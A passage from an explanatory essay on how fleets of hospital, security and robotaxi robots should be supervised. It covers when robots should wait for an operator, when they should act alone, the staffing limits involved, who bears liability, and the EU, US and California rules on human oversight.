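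Drones need separate return heights as well as separate landing places. With 10 metres between them, eight drones would fill the range from 50 to 120 metres, the maximum height for many European drones. They would still pass through each other's levels on the way down, so the software should also stagger their landings, starting with the drone that has the least power. If the pad was full, the rest could land at an emergency site.

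If the central system fails, robots can coordinate over short-range radio, which is especially useful when they are stuck behind one another. Smith warns that this kind of jam is hard to clear among robotaxis if the software treats every car as independent.

All these designs need testing with many robots at once. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Koopman suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. A hospital could run a similar drill by disconnecting its robots from the network on a quiet night and checking whether the escape routes stay clear.

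### Restarting and moving the robots

A robot should not always start moving again as soon as its connection returns, because a firefighter may be pushing it or a patient may be lying in front of it. The safest rule is that anyone may stop a robot, but only a trained person who can see its surroundings may restart it. If somebody on the scene has moved the robot, they should confirm that they have let go and that the way is clear before it is restarted.

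At 30 seconds per robot, four operators need seven and a half minutes to check sixty robots. A robot that lost its connection for a few seconds in an empty corridor could reasonably resume by itself. The others should return in small groups, starting with those whose tasks are urgent, so that they don't all send new requests at once. In surgery, the two surgeons have to agree on the handover. Artifon and colleagues had the remote surgeon stay at the console after a disconnection, ready to resume if the team fixed the problem.

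Responders may also need to move a robot before any operator is free. Waymo lets emergency workers disengage its cars' driving system and move them manually. According to Futurism, Waymo told SFGATE that first responders had asked for this ability and that the company wants to limit its use. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of San Francisco's emergency management department, complained that responders were becoming "default roadside assistance". A fire crew must be able to clear its own path, but an officer who is moving a car is unavailable for other work.

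Recovery crews must also be able to find the robots. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance* quotes a towing operator who said crews could spend 10 minutes to an hour looking for a car because Waymo did not share exact locations. A hospital robot should report its floor and last known position before its battery runs out, and a flashing light would help people find it in smoke.

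Getting hold of the company can be just as hard. During the blackout, San Francisco's mayor phoned Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road, and later asked for a direct line. Regulators have since become involved. *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) describes federal pressure on developers, and Texas will require emergency response plans, according to *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (EMS1, 2026).

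Much of the solution for a hospital or security robot is mechanical. A heavy robot whose brakes lock without power needs a release that works with a flat battery and a label strangers can understand. An intruder could use the same release, so security robots need some protection from misuse. A security robot could let anyone push it but keep its camera recording and send an alarm. A medicine robot could roll freely with its drawers still locked.

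## When a machine should act without waiting for a person

A robot whose request goes unanswered could carry out its own decision instead of entering its fallback state. This makes sense when its mistakes are likely to do less harm than waiting for a person to answer.

### The cost of acting and the cost of asking

The expected cost of acting alone is the robot's error rate multiplied by the harm an error does. The expected cost of asking is the person's error rate multiplied by the same harm, plus the cost of the delay. Acting alone is cheaper when:

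Wait > (robot's error rate − person's error rate) × harm of an error ÷ cost per minute of delay

Suppose the delivery robot in the hospital fire proposes a detour. The robot chooses a bad detour 6% of the time, and the guard approves a bad one 2% of the time. If one minute of delay does 1 unit of harm and a bad detour does 100, acting alone does 6 units of harm on average. Asking the guard does 2 units on average, plus 1 for every minute of waiting, so acting alone does less harm when the wait is longer than 4 minutes.

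If overload raises the guard's error rate to 5%, the break-even wait falls to 1 minute. Overload therefore weakens the case for asking the guard, because the answer takes longer and is less likely to be right. A mistake may do far more harm, for example if the detour crosses a stairwell that people are using to escape. With a harm of 5,000, the break-even wait is 200 minutes for a guard with a normal workload and 50 minutes for an overloaded one.

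The wait includes both the time in the queue and the time the guard spends on the request. In the sixty-robot example, the wait is about 2 minutes on an ordinary night, so the robot should ask. When requests triple, the wait is about 10 minutes, and the robot should choose an ordinary detour by itself. It should still ask about the stairwell, even in the worst case, when an answer takes 40 minutes.

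A company needs measured error rates to use this rule. Reliably distinguishing a 6% error rate from a 2% one takes roughly 400 test cases each for the robots and the guards, and some of the guards' cases should come when they are overloaded. If the robot makes fewer mistakes than the guard, asking the guard only adds errors and delay.

### Moving aside while waiting

The fallback state is a third option. Suppose the robot can wait in an alcove. Getting there and back costs 2 units, but the delay then costs only 0.1 a minute because the robot no longer blocks the corridor. The guard still answers eventually and is wrong 2% of the time. The expected costs are:

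| Time until the guard's answer | Act alone | Wait in the corridor | Wait in the alcove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 6 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 3 minutes | 6 | 5 | 4.3 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 12 | 5 |
| 40 minutes | 6 | 42 | 8 |

Waiting in the alcove is the best option when the wait is between about 2 and 20 minutes. Without an alcove, the robot should act alone whenever the wait exceeds 4 minutes. A hospital that worries about autonomous mistakes can therefore prevent some of them by giving its robots better places to wait. This works only if the guard's answers are accurate enough. If the guard is wrong 5% of the time, waiting in the alcove leads to a loss of at least 7, so acting alone is always better.

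### How sure the machine has to be

A robot may be almost certain about one detour and unsure about the next, but an average error rate doesn't show this difference. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a program, LookOut, that took such uncertainty into account. It estimated from the text of an email how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting, then opened the calendar, asked the user or did nothing, depending on which had the highest expected value.

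The same method would work for a patrol robot that detects a shape on the floor. Suppose the penalty is 10 for sending a medical team to a pile of clothes, 90 for ignoring a collapsed person, and 2 for asking the guard, who always answers correctly. The robot should ignore the shape if the probability that it is a person is below about 2%, send the team if it is above 80%, and ask in between. If the guard is busy and the penalty for asking is 8, the robot should ask only when the probability is between about 9% and 20%. If the penalty for asking is above 9, the robot should never ask.

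Horvitz pointed out that these thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted action is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be surer before acting. Failing to help is worse when the user is in a hurry, so the program should act even when it is less sure the user wants help. A guard in a fire is both concentrating and in a hurry, and it is not obvious which effect is larger.

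LookOut's mistakes did little harm, because a user could close an unwanted calendar in a second. Its thresholds would be a poor starting point for a robot, but the method still applies if somebody reassesses how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Taking a decision back

A person may also never answer. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe studied this problem in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), using software assistants called Fridays. About ten people in a research group at the University of Southern California used them in the second half of 2000. For instance, a Friday might have to decide whether to tell colleagues that its user would be late for a meeting.

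An early version waited indefinitely for the user's answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then gave users five minutes to answer, after which the Friday decided by itself. This ended the indefinite waiting but did not make the software better at deciding. One Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

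The final version planned a sequence of steps, such as asking the user, postponing the meeting to allow more time for an answer, and deciding alone only if none came. To choose a sequence, it compared the quality of the user's decisions with its own and considered how likely an answer was at each moment and how much harm waiting and postponing would do. It could postpone the same meeting at most three times.

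Postponing a meeting, like waiting in the alcove, gives the user more time to answer. In one of the researchers' examples, postponing helped most when the chance of an answer was neither very high nor very low. Extra time makes little difference if the user is about to answer anyway or can't be reached.

Scerri and colleagues also showed that a machine should take a decision back only if the expected harm from further waiting is greater than the benefit of the person's better judgement. This counts against simple timers. If every minute of waiting does the same harm and an answer is equally likely in each, the situation after 10 minutes is the same as at the start, so a machine that was right to ask should keep waiting. The break-even wait of 4 minutes therefore refers to the time still to come, not the time already spent.

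In a real control room, a long silence may mean that the queue is longer than expected or that the connection has failed, and either would be a reason for a robot to stop waiting. The robot could estimate the remaining wait better if it received its place in the queue from the control room's computer.

Over seven months, the Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and the Fridays usually made at least half of these changes without asking. The researchers report that the final version consistently made sensible decisions, but they were among its users, so this was not an independent test. They also assumed that a user who answered was always right, which would be too optimistic for an overloaded operator.

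### Asking when uncertainty is high

These methods need good probabilities, but language models can assign very high confidence to wrong answers. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with KnowNo, a system that uses conformal prediction. This statistical method turns unreliable confidence scores into a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

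Suppose somebody tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. KnowNo works as follows:

1. Before the robot starts work, researchers test the language model on 400 scenarios with known answers. They set a cut-off so that the right option scores above it in, say, 85% of cases.
2. In the kitchen, the model suggests up to four actions. The software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a confidence score.
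3. The robot discards every option below the cut-off.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If there are several, it asks the person to choose.

If the cut-off is 0.3 and the plastic bowl scores 0.5 and the metal one 0.35, both remain and the robot asks. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.1, it goes ahead with the plastic bowl. For 400 scenarios and a target of 85%, the basic method sets the cut-off at the 341st highest of the scores that the model gave to the right answers. Ren and colleagues made the method slightly stricter in case the scenarios were unrepresentative.

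The robot sorting toy food in a test completed 74% of its tasks with help, close to the target of 75%, compared with 38% without help. But it asked for help in 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. In the kitchen, it asked in 67% of the trials, while a simpler method needed help in 81% for about the same success rate. These rates are acceptable for one robot with a person beside it, but sixty robots asking this often would overwhelm four operators.

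KnowNo keeps the error rate roughly constant and lets the number of requests for help vary. When Ren and colleagues tried it with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, it still met its target but requested help 86% of the time. Control-room operators in a crisis, however, can answer only a limited number of requests, so they must answer the ones where their help prevents the most harm. KnowNo also does not account for the harm caused by delay.

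### Newer methods

Researchers have since extended this work to robots whose AI models control movements directly. *INSIGHT* (2025) measures a model's uncertainty at each small step of its output and uses software to track how that uncertainty changes over time and decide when to request help. It describes conformal prediction as mainly useful for comparison, as a "diagnostic baseline", and calls for methods designed for long sequences of movements.

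*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) distinguishes between an unclear instruction and one the robot cannot carry out. The system generates ten possible sequences of movements, predicts the result of each and describes the results in words. An AI model then compares the descriptions with the instruction. If several seem to fit, the robot asks the person to clarify. If none does, it asks a person to steer it through the task and learns from the correction.

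When the robot had to put a cup in a bin, people's help took up 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when people watched and stepped in as they saw fit, and 16% when the robot asked whenever several versions of its control model disagreed. Yuan and colleagues counted a spoken question as only one step, but an operator in a control room would first have to understand the situation, so the real reduction in effort would probably be smaller. Asking questions also raised the success rate for ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points, though that is only about three more successes in 20 trials.

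*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to a control room. Twenty people supervised a Spot robot dog exploring outdoors while also checking whether software had labelled objects in photographs correctly. A machine-learning system alerted them when the robot seemed unlikely to make progress alone and a person seemed likely to help. It had learned from 134 simulated missions, including data from the group's earlier experiment with novices and experts.

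The researchers compared it with no alerts and with a fixed rule, which sent an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or covered no new ground for 10. Each session lasted 10 minutes:

| Average result per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Number of alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | None | 47% | 63% |
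| Workload, out of 100 | 52 | 44 | 39 |

The robot explored more with fewer interruptions, which suggests that a robot should consider both whether it is in trouble and whether a person is likely to help. The participants were mostly novices and had only one robot, and the learned system did not account for how busy they were with the photographs. Jiang and colleagues leave the case where several robots compete for an operator's attention to future work.

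None of these results shows which method would work best in a hospital. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of safe robotic manipulation, warns that results on requests for help depend heavily on the choice of thresholds and calibration data. A supplier could make its robots seem more independent just by raising the level of uncertainty at which they ask for help.

### Where the calculation can mislead

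A robot's confidence is least reliable in unfamiliar conditions. KnowNo's statistical guarantee holds only if new situations resemble those used to calibrate it, and a burning ward probably would not. Suppose the delivery robot uses its usual error rate of 6%, but smoke has raised the real rate to 30%. If the guard is still wrong only 2% of the time, the break-even wait is 28 minutes, but the robot calculates 4. Faced with a 10-minute wait, it would act alone, with an expected loss of 30, compared with 12 if it asked the guard.

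The guard may also do worse in smoke. If the guard's error rate is 20%, the break-even wait is 10 minutes, because only the difference between the two error rates matters. A cautious design would assume a higher error rate for the robot whenever its sensors detect conditions it was not tested in. The sensors may detect smoke even when the robot cannot detect that its decision is wrong.

A whole fleet can also make the same mistake. If sixty robots make independent errors 6% of the time, about four choose a bad detour. If they all follow the same faulty rule, there may instead be a 6% chance that all sixty do. The average number of errors is the same, so the calculation gives the same result for both cases, even though people can walk around four badly placed robots and sixty could block every exit.

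Connected humanoid robots can pass on what they learn, and Nguyen and colleagues list the spread of unsafe knowledge through a fleet as one of the risks of connecting them. A company could reduce this risk by limiting how many robots may make the same type of decision alone before a person has checked one such decision.

The calculation also puts every harm on a single scale. If a minute's delay counts as 1 and an injury as 100, a stopped robot that delays 200 people by a minute each does more harm than the injury. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1998) objected to adding up harms in this way. He imagined a man trapped and in pain in a television station's transmitter room during a World Cup match. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast, but Scanlon argued that it would be right to do so however many people were watching.

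Defenders of adding up harms can reply that societies accept some risk of injury for convenience. Lower speed limits would save lives, for example, but few people want them reduced to walking pace. A detour also creates only a risk of injury, unlike the certain suffering in Scanlon's example. A reasonable compromise would let a robot risk injuring someone only to prevent another threat to health. The robot could then never take a dangerous detour to avoid delivering linen late, but it might be allowed to take one for blood.

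Even then, the benefit and the risk may fall on different people. A detour through a ward could bring blood to one patient sooner but endanger others. A more accurate estimate of the robot's error rate wouldn't settle whether that is fair, so the hospital has to decide in advance which routes are acceptable.

### Force and irreversible treatment

Some people would go further and require human approval for certain actions regardless of the calculation. The Fridays had a mild version of this rule. Users could forbid them to act alone in particular situations, and they then also avoided earlier steps that might lead to a forbidden action. A hospital or police department could similarly forbid robots to use force or give irreversible treatment without approval.

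One argument for a ban is that the estimates may be wrong. With a harm of 5,000, a robot with accurate estimates would already wait for hours, but one that greatly overestimates how much harm delay causes could still act within minutes. A ban does not depend on these estimates, and an inspector can more easily check whether a company has followed it.

Attackers could also exploit an exception that lets a security robot use force when nobody answers its request. They could prevent an answer by jamming the robot's radio or flooding the control room with false alarms, and better sensors would not solve this problem. Christof Heyns, then a United Nations expert on unlawful killings, raised a moral objection in 2013. He argued that machines should not have the power of life and death over people, partly because they have no morality and cannot die themselves.

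The main argument for letting a robot act without waiting for a person is that delay also kills, and failing to treat someone in time is as irreversible as treating them wrongly. The break-even wait of 200 minutes assumes that delay does little harm. Suppose a robot makes a fatal mistake in 6% of emergency treatments and a surgeon in 2%, and each minute without treatment adds 1 percentage point to the risk of death. The break-even wait is then 4 minutes, whatever value one puts on a life, because mistakes and delay both cause deaths.

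Air defence shows why it is hard to decide whether a machine should use force without waiting for a person. A crew may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, so some defensive systems can fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. The crews' presence did not prevent these deaths, though requiring their approval might have made the system too slow against real missiles.

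A security robot rarely faces such a short deadline, because it can usually retreat, close a door or follow someone at a distance. The case for always requiring a person's approval before it uses force against anyone therefore seems strong. People could still die because of this policy if, for example, a gunman were shooting at them and the robot had lost its connection. Supporters have to accept that risk, but they can reasonably argue that such cases are rarer than mistaken identifications and deliberate jamming.

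A complete ban on robots acting without a person's approval is harder to defend in medicine than in security. The patient who bears the risk of a mistake usually also benefits from speed, and a doctor can authorise a treatment in advance for clearly defined conditions. Where approval is mandatory, the hospital or police force must also provide someone who has enough time and information to refuse it.

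### Why people let a defibrillator decide

People already let a machine make one life-or-death medical decision. An automated external defibrillator analyses the heart's rhythm through two pads on the patient's chest and decides whether to give an electric shock. Some models deliver the shock automatically after a warning, while others require the rescuer to press a button. Pressing the button is a form of consent, but most bystanders cannot judge the rhythm, and their job is to make sure that nobody is touching the patient.

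The defibrillator only has to check for a few dangerous heart rhythms that a shock may correct. It doesn't diagnose why the person collapsed or choose between treatments. Rescuers also make its task easier by attaching it only to people who are unresponsive and not breathing normally.

Engineers can measure an automated external defibrillator's error rate by testing it on heart recordings that cardiologists have already classified. In 1997, an American Heart Association task force recommended that these devices detect more than 90% of cases of coarse ventricular fibrillation, the most common rhythm that needs a shock. It also recommended that they withhold a shock for more than 99% of normal rhythms.

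The decision is also urgent because, without resuscitation, the chance of surviving ventricular fibrillation falls by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points a minute. If a device missed 10% of the cases that need a shock, and every miss were fatal, an expert who never made a mistake would still have to answer within about a minute and a half to save more patients than the device. In practice, a miss is less serious because the device checks the rhythm again every few minutes.

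Terence Valenzuela and colleagues (2000) studied casino security officers who had learned to use defibrillators. Among people with ventricular fibrillation whose collapse someone had witnessed, 74% survived if they got a shock within 3 minutes, and 49% if it came later. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result fits what doctors know about delay. The study also shows that non-medical staff can use the machine well.

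Implanted defibrillators give shocks without anyone pressing a button. James Daubert and colleagues (2008) found that 83 of 719 patients in one trial had received at least one inappropriate shock. Doctors still use these devices because an untreated dangerous rhythm can kill within minutes, often before anyone could help. Arthur Moss and colleagues (2012) later reduced the number of patients who received inappropriate treatment by about three-quarters, either by making the devices wait longer or by having them respond only to faster rhythms. A short wait can be useful even when no person is available to step in, because some abnormal rhythms stop by themselves.

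Few decisions that security or medical robots face are this suitable for a machine. Stopping when someone steps in front of the robot comes close, because the decision is simple, engineers can test it thousands of times, and a person could not react fast enough. Deciding that a casualty is dead is also urgent, but nobody has measured how often triage robots get it wrong with real disaster victims. Whether a stranger in a corridor is dangerous is a broad question, because the answer depends on what that person intends.

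## Who is responsible, and what the rules require

Suppose an explosion injures 40 people in a hospital where one operator supervises six triage robots. One robot gives low priority to a woman who is bleeding internally. It marks the rating as uncertain and requests a check, but the operator is steering another robot out of a doorway and doesn't see the request for nine minutes. By then the medics have gone to other casualties, and the woman dies.

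The hospital employs the operator and rents the robots from a fleet company, which bought them from a manufacturer. A fire officer is the incident commander, who directs the whole response. All of them made decisions that may have contributed to the death:

| Person or organisation | What they controlled | Question for them |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Which robot to help first | Why did the request wait nine minutes? |
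| Hospital | Staffing and training | Why did one person have six robots? |
| Fleet company | How the software ranks requests | Why didn't a doubtful casualty come before a blocked doorway? |
| Manufacturer | How the robot assesses people and reports doubt | Why did it assign a low priority when it was unsure? |
| Incident commander | Where the medics went | Why did they rely on a result nobody had checked? |

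The operator would rarely have to pay damages, because in English and American law an employer is usually liable for harm that its staff negligently cause at work. But the operator could lose their job or face prosecution. The woman's family could also sue the hospital for putting one person in charge of six robots. The rental contract may determine whether the hospital or the fleet company ultimately pays, so a hospital should check whether it has agreed to cover every claim involving an unanswered request.

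A new EU Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue the manufacturer. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. The family would have to prove that a defect caused the death, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer would probably reply that the robot had no defect, because it detected its own uncertainty and requested help. If the court agrees, the question is again whether the operator was responsible.

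### How operators absorb the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people often blame operators for the failures of systems that the operators could barely control. Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

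One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the plane into a stall and failed to recover. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. Under certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. She argues that this left the pilots as the only part of the system that could officially have failed.

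A robot that requests help puts its operator in a similar position. The log will include the robot's report of uncertainty and the nine minutes that passed without an answer. Investigators will understand the delay only if the company also records what the other five robots needed from the operator at the time.

Elish offers a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians escaped most of the blame. The machine had wrongly indicated that it had not delivered a dose, and investigators had traced the accidents to the manufacturer before the press reported them. Elish expects operators to take the blame mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents in which they seem to have had a chance to act. A death in a hospital explosion, with an unanswered request in the log, fits that description.

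Her argument rests on a few well-known accidents and how the American media covered them, so it can't show how often this happens, and it concerns public perceptions, not legal liability. In some of her cases, the operators made serious mistakes. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to recognise her. Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. That outcome supports Elish, but federal investigators found that the driver had been streaming a television show on her phone.

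### The case for a named person

Aviation deliberately puts responsibility on one person. Elish notes that American rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and give the pilot final authority over it. Helen Nissenbaum (1996) called the danger of having no such person the problem of "many hands", in which each of the many people who contributed to a failure can blame the others. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) argue that it should always be possible to trace an autonomous system's actions back to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it.

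Accountability may also make operators more careful. Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that students in a flight simulation relied less blindly on automation when they expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But accountability does not give operators more time, and few guards can refuse to supervise another robot the way a pilot can refuse to take off.

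It would be fairer to hold the operator responsible for how they used the time they had, and a duty manager responsible for the number of robots and operators. The manager could then no longer blame the operator for failures caused by understaffing.

Britain has gone further for cars. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government planned to implement fully in 2027, a person in the driving seat will generally be immune from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself, and a company will be responsible instead.

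### Whom people blame in experiments

Experiments give some support to Elish. In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to judge crashes in which a human and a machine had shared control of a car. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, but when both did, they blamed the human more. The hospital case is roughly like the second, since the robot chose the wrong priority and the operator didn't correct it.

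By contrast, Peng Liu and Yong Du (2022) found that people tended to blame automation and its makers more than a human driver for a similar crash. Whom people blame for an accident may therefore depend on whether they think of the machine as the driver or as a tool.

An operator who misses a problem could be more likely to lose in court if the robot had warned of it. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors to judge a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI had detected the bleeding, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. A robot that reports every slight doubt could therefore shift liability from its manufacturer to its operator.

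None of these experiments seems to have involved an operator who was busy with several other machines. It would be useful to know whether jurors change their minds when they learn that the operator was also handling five other robots.

### Human oversight in EU law

The EU's AI Act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses, so Article 14, on human oversight, would probably apply to the robot. The manufacturer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its results, override them and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

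The Act does not limit how many robots one person may oversee. A court could reasonably decide that nobody can effectively oversee six robots among 40 casualties, but it would probably consider the question only after someone had died. Article 14 also requires a design that helps overseers stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the machine. This is a weak safeguard, because training and instructions cannot prevent that tendency, according to a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey.

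When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators could have also required a second person to confirm that a casualty is dead, but the Act contains no such rule.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices. Systems on the market by then are generally exempt until their makers significantly change the design. The Act also excludes systems built only for military use, which would include most robots that evacuate wounded soldiers.

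The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, sets more concrete requirements for autonomous mobile machines that need a remote supervisor. The supervisor must receive an accurate view of the machine's movements and an alert when it needs intervention. The supervisory function may let the supervisor start the machine, stop it or bring it to a safe position, but only if they can see the area where it is working. The machine must not operate when this function is inactive.

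That last requirement prevents a company from running robots with nobody connected to them. But a delivery robot that loses its network in a fire may have to stop while it is blocking a doorway, unless its designers have made moving aside part of a safe stop. The Regulation also doesn't limit the number of machines per supervisor, so a company could comply with the rule even if sixty robots sent alerts to one supervisor who could not respond to them all.

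### Surgical robots in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews surgical robots as medical devices. Most have reached the market after the manufacturer showed that they were substantially equivalent to an existing device. This route works well for a new robot that a surgeon controls throughout. A robot that operated alone, like the one in the gallbladder experiment, would have no obvious equivalent and would probably need a fuller review. The FDA has no separate route for each level of surgical autonomy.

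The FDA considers whether people can use a device safely. Its 2016 guidance recommends testing critical tasks under realistic conditions, with at least 15 people from each group of users. A manufacturer could use such a test to measure how well a surgeon responds when two robots need help at once. But the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine, so how many operations one surgeon may supervise is mainly up to hospitals, states and professional bodies.

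### California's rules for robotaxis

The rules for robotaxis are the nearest model for fleets of security and hospital robots, because they cover remote staff and emergency crews as well as the machines. California passed the law AB 1777 in 2024. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted broader regulations on 28 April 2026, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

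Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, both on a dedicated telephone line and through a voice link at the car. The person who answers must understand the car's situation.

The telephone line must meet the 30-second limit whenever the cars are on public roads, including on the night of an earthquake. But the state relies on companies to certify in their permit applications that they will comply. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, had asked for regular data on actual response times and complained that the regulations did not require any.

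The 30-second limit also applies only to calls from officials. The rules do not appear to set a maximum time for answering a car's own request. In a crisis, a company could meet the limit by moving staff from the cars' requests to the phones, which would leave more cars waiting in the street.

Emergency officials can also order robotaxis out of an area. The company then has two minutes to tell its fleet to leave or stay away, though a car stuck behind another stalled car may be unable to leave. Cities need to prepare in advance, because the January 2026 draft rules (California DMV, 2026) give companies 30 business days to provide an official with the information needed to start sending these orders. A town that first asks on the day of a wildfire may not get that information in time.

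California came close to regulating how many vehicles one person can monitor. A 2024 draft would have made companies assess how many vehicles each remote driver or assistant could safely monitor and report the maximum to the DMV (Lockridge, 2024, *California Wants Input on Autonomous Truck Regs*). In its January 2026 draft, the California DMV instead asked companies to describe how they assign requests and decide how many assistants must be available. The DMV's adopted rules for commercial services apply the remote-staff requirements to those services as well.

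The later wording suits a company like Waymo, whose assistants share all the requests, better than a fixed number of cars per person would. But it lets the company choose its own standard. Inside Global Tech reports that the DMV will evaluate each company's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the service is safe enough, so the DMV can still refuse a permit. The January draft also asked companies to explain how they test their plans for responding to incidents, such as through simulations or dry runs. This is the closest California comes to requiring companies to test for a surge in requests, but the draft did not specify how many cars should request help at once or how quickly they should get an answer.

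New data on stopped cars may not reveal a backlog either. Companies must report each "immobilization", including how long it lasted and whether several of their cars stopped together. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the definition covers cars that need a human driver at the scene or a remote driver. A car that waits ten minutes for advice and then drives on by itself would not count. In the San Francisco blackout, people had to fetch only a small share of the cars that stopped, so reports on a similar blackout could omit most of the stops.

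Fatigue rules are uneven too. People who remotely drive heavy trucks must follow truckers' limits of 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour period. People who remotely drive other vehicles have no such limit, according to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), although fatigue makes them less alert too.

Police can now issue a notice when a robotaxi breaks a traffic law. Inside Global Tech dates this power from 1 July 2026, while the Assembly's paper gives 1 January. The notice carries no set penalty. Koopman told ABC7 News (*Driverless cars can now get citations*) that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a large company anyway, and that the important thing is what happens afterwards.

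The DMV's new power to reduce a company's fleet, area or hours is more useful. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it rarely did. If a company's remote staff cannot keep up, the DMV can now reduce the number of cars until they can. The rules may still change, because the California Teamsters union has vowed legal action against them.

### Staffing limits in other fields

Limits on how many people or machines one worker may handle already exist elsewhere:

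| Worker | Limit |
|---|---|
| Intensive care nurse in California | 2 patients |
| Anaesthesiologist directing other staff, under US Medicare payment rules | 4 operations at once |
| Flight attendant in the United States | 50 passenger seats |
| Supervisor at an emergency, under US federal guidance | About 5 subordinates, as a recommendation |
| Remote safety operator for robotaxis, under Chinese guidelines from 2023 | 3 cars |

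At least one country has set a ratio of remote operators to robotaxis, and the FAA sets similar limits for police drones case by case, through waivers. There appears to be no comparable limit for hospital or patrol robots.

The case for such limits is reasonable but not conclusive. Michael Burns and colleagues (2022) studied almost 580,000 operations in the United States. After adjusting for risk, they found that 5.1% of patients died or had serious complications when an anaesthesiologist covered one to two operations at once, compared with 5.7% when an anaesthesiologist covered three to four. Other differences between hospitals could explain part of the gap. In Massachusetts, Anica Law and colleagues (2018) found no clear improvement in patients' survival after the state limited intensive care nurses to one or two patients each. Most nurses already had fewer than two, so the law changed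 little.

Nursing ratios also allow for emergencies. California's limit on patients per nurse applies at all times, including during breaks, and hospitals must add nurses when patients are sicker. If an emergency suddenly brings in more patients, the hospital has to show that it promptly tried to restore the ratio. In December 2020, when COVID-19 patients filled the wards, the state temporarily let intensive care nurses take three patients each. A limit for robot operators would probably need a similar exception, although a hospital can also reduce an operator's load by parking some of the robots.

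Even a strict limit on the number of robots per operator would not guarantee quick answers. In the sixty-robot example, China's limit for robotaxis would require 20 operators instead of four. If every robot requested help at once, the longest wait would fall from 28 minutes but would still be 4 minutes. Few companies would buy robots that needed so many staff.

Aviation has a better model for preparing for a surge. Besides requiring enough flight attendants, American rules require manufacturers to show that a full airliner can be evacuated in 90 seconds, in the dark and with half of its exits blocked. The volunteers know it is a test, so a real evacuation may take longer, but the manufacturer still has to meet a fixed limit. A similar rule for robots could require a company to have its whole fleet request help at once, with part of the network switched off, and to publish how long it took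 to answer the most urgent request. No current rule for security or medical robots appears to require this.
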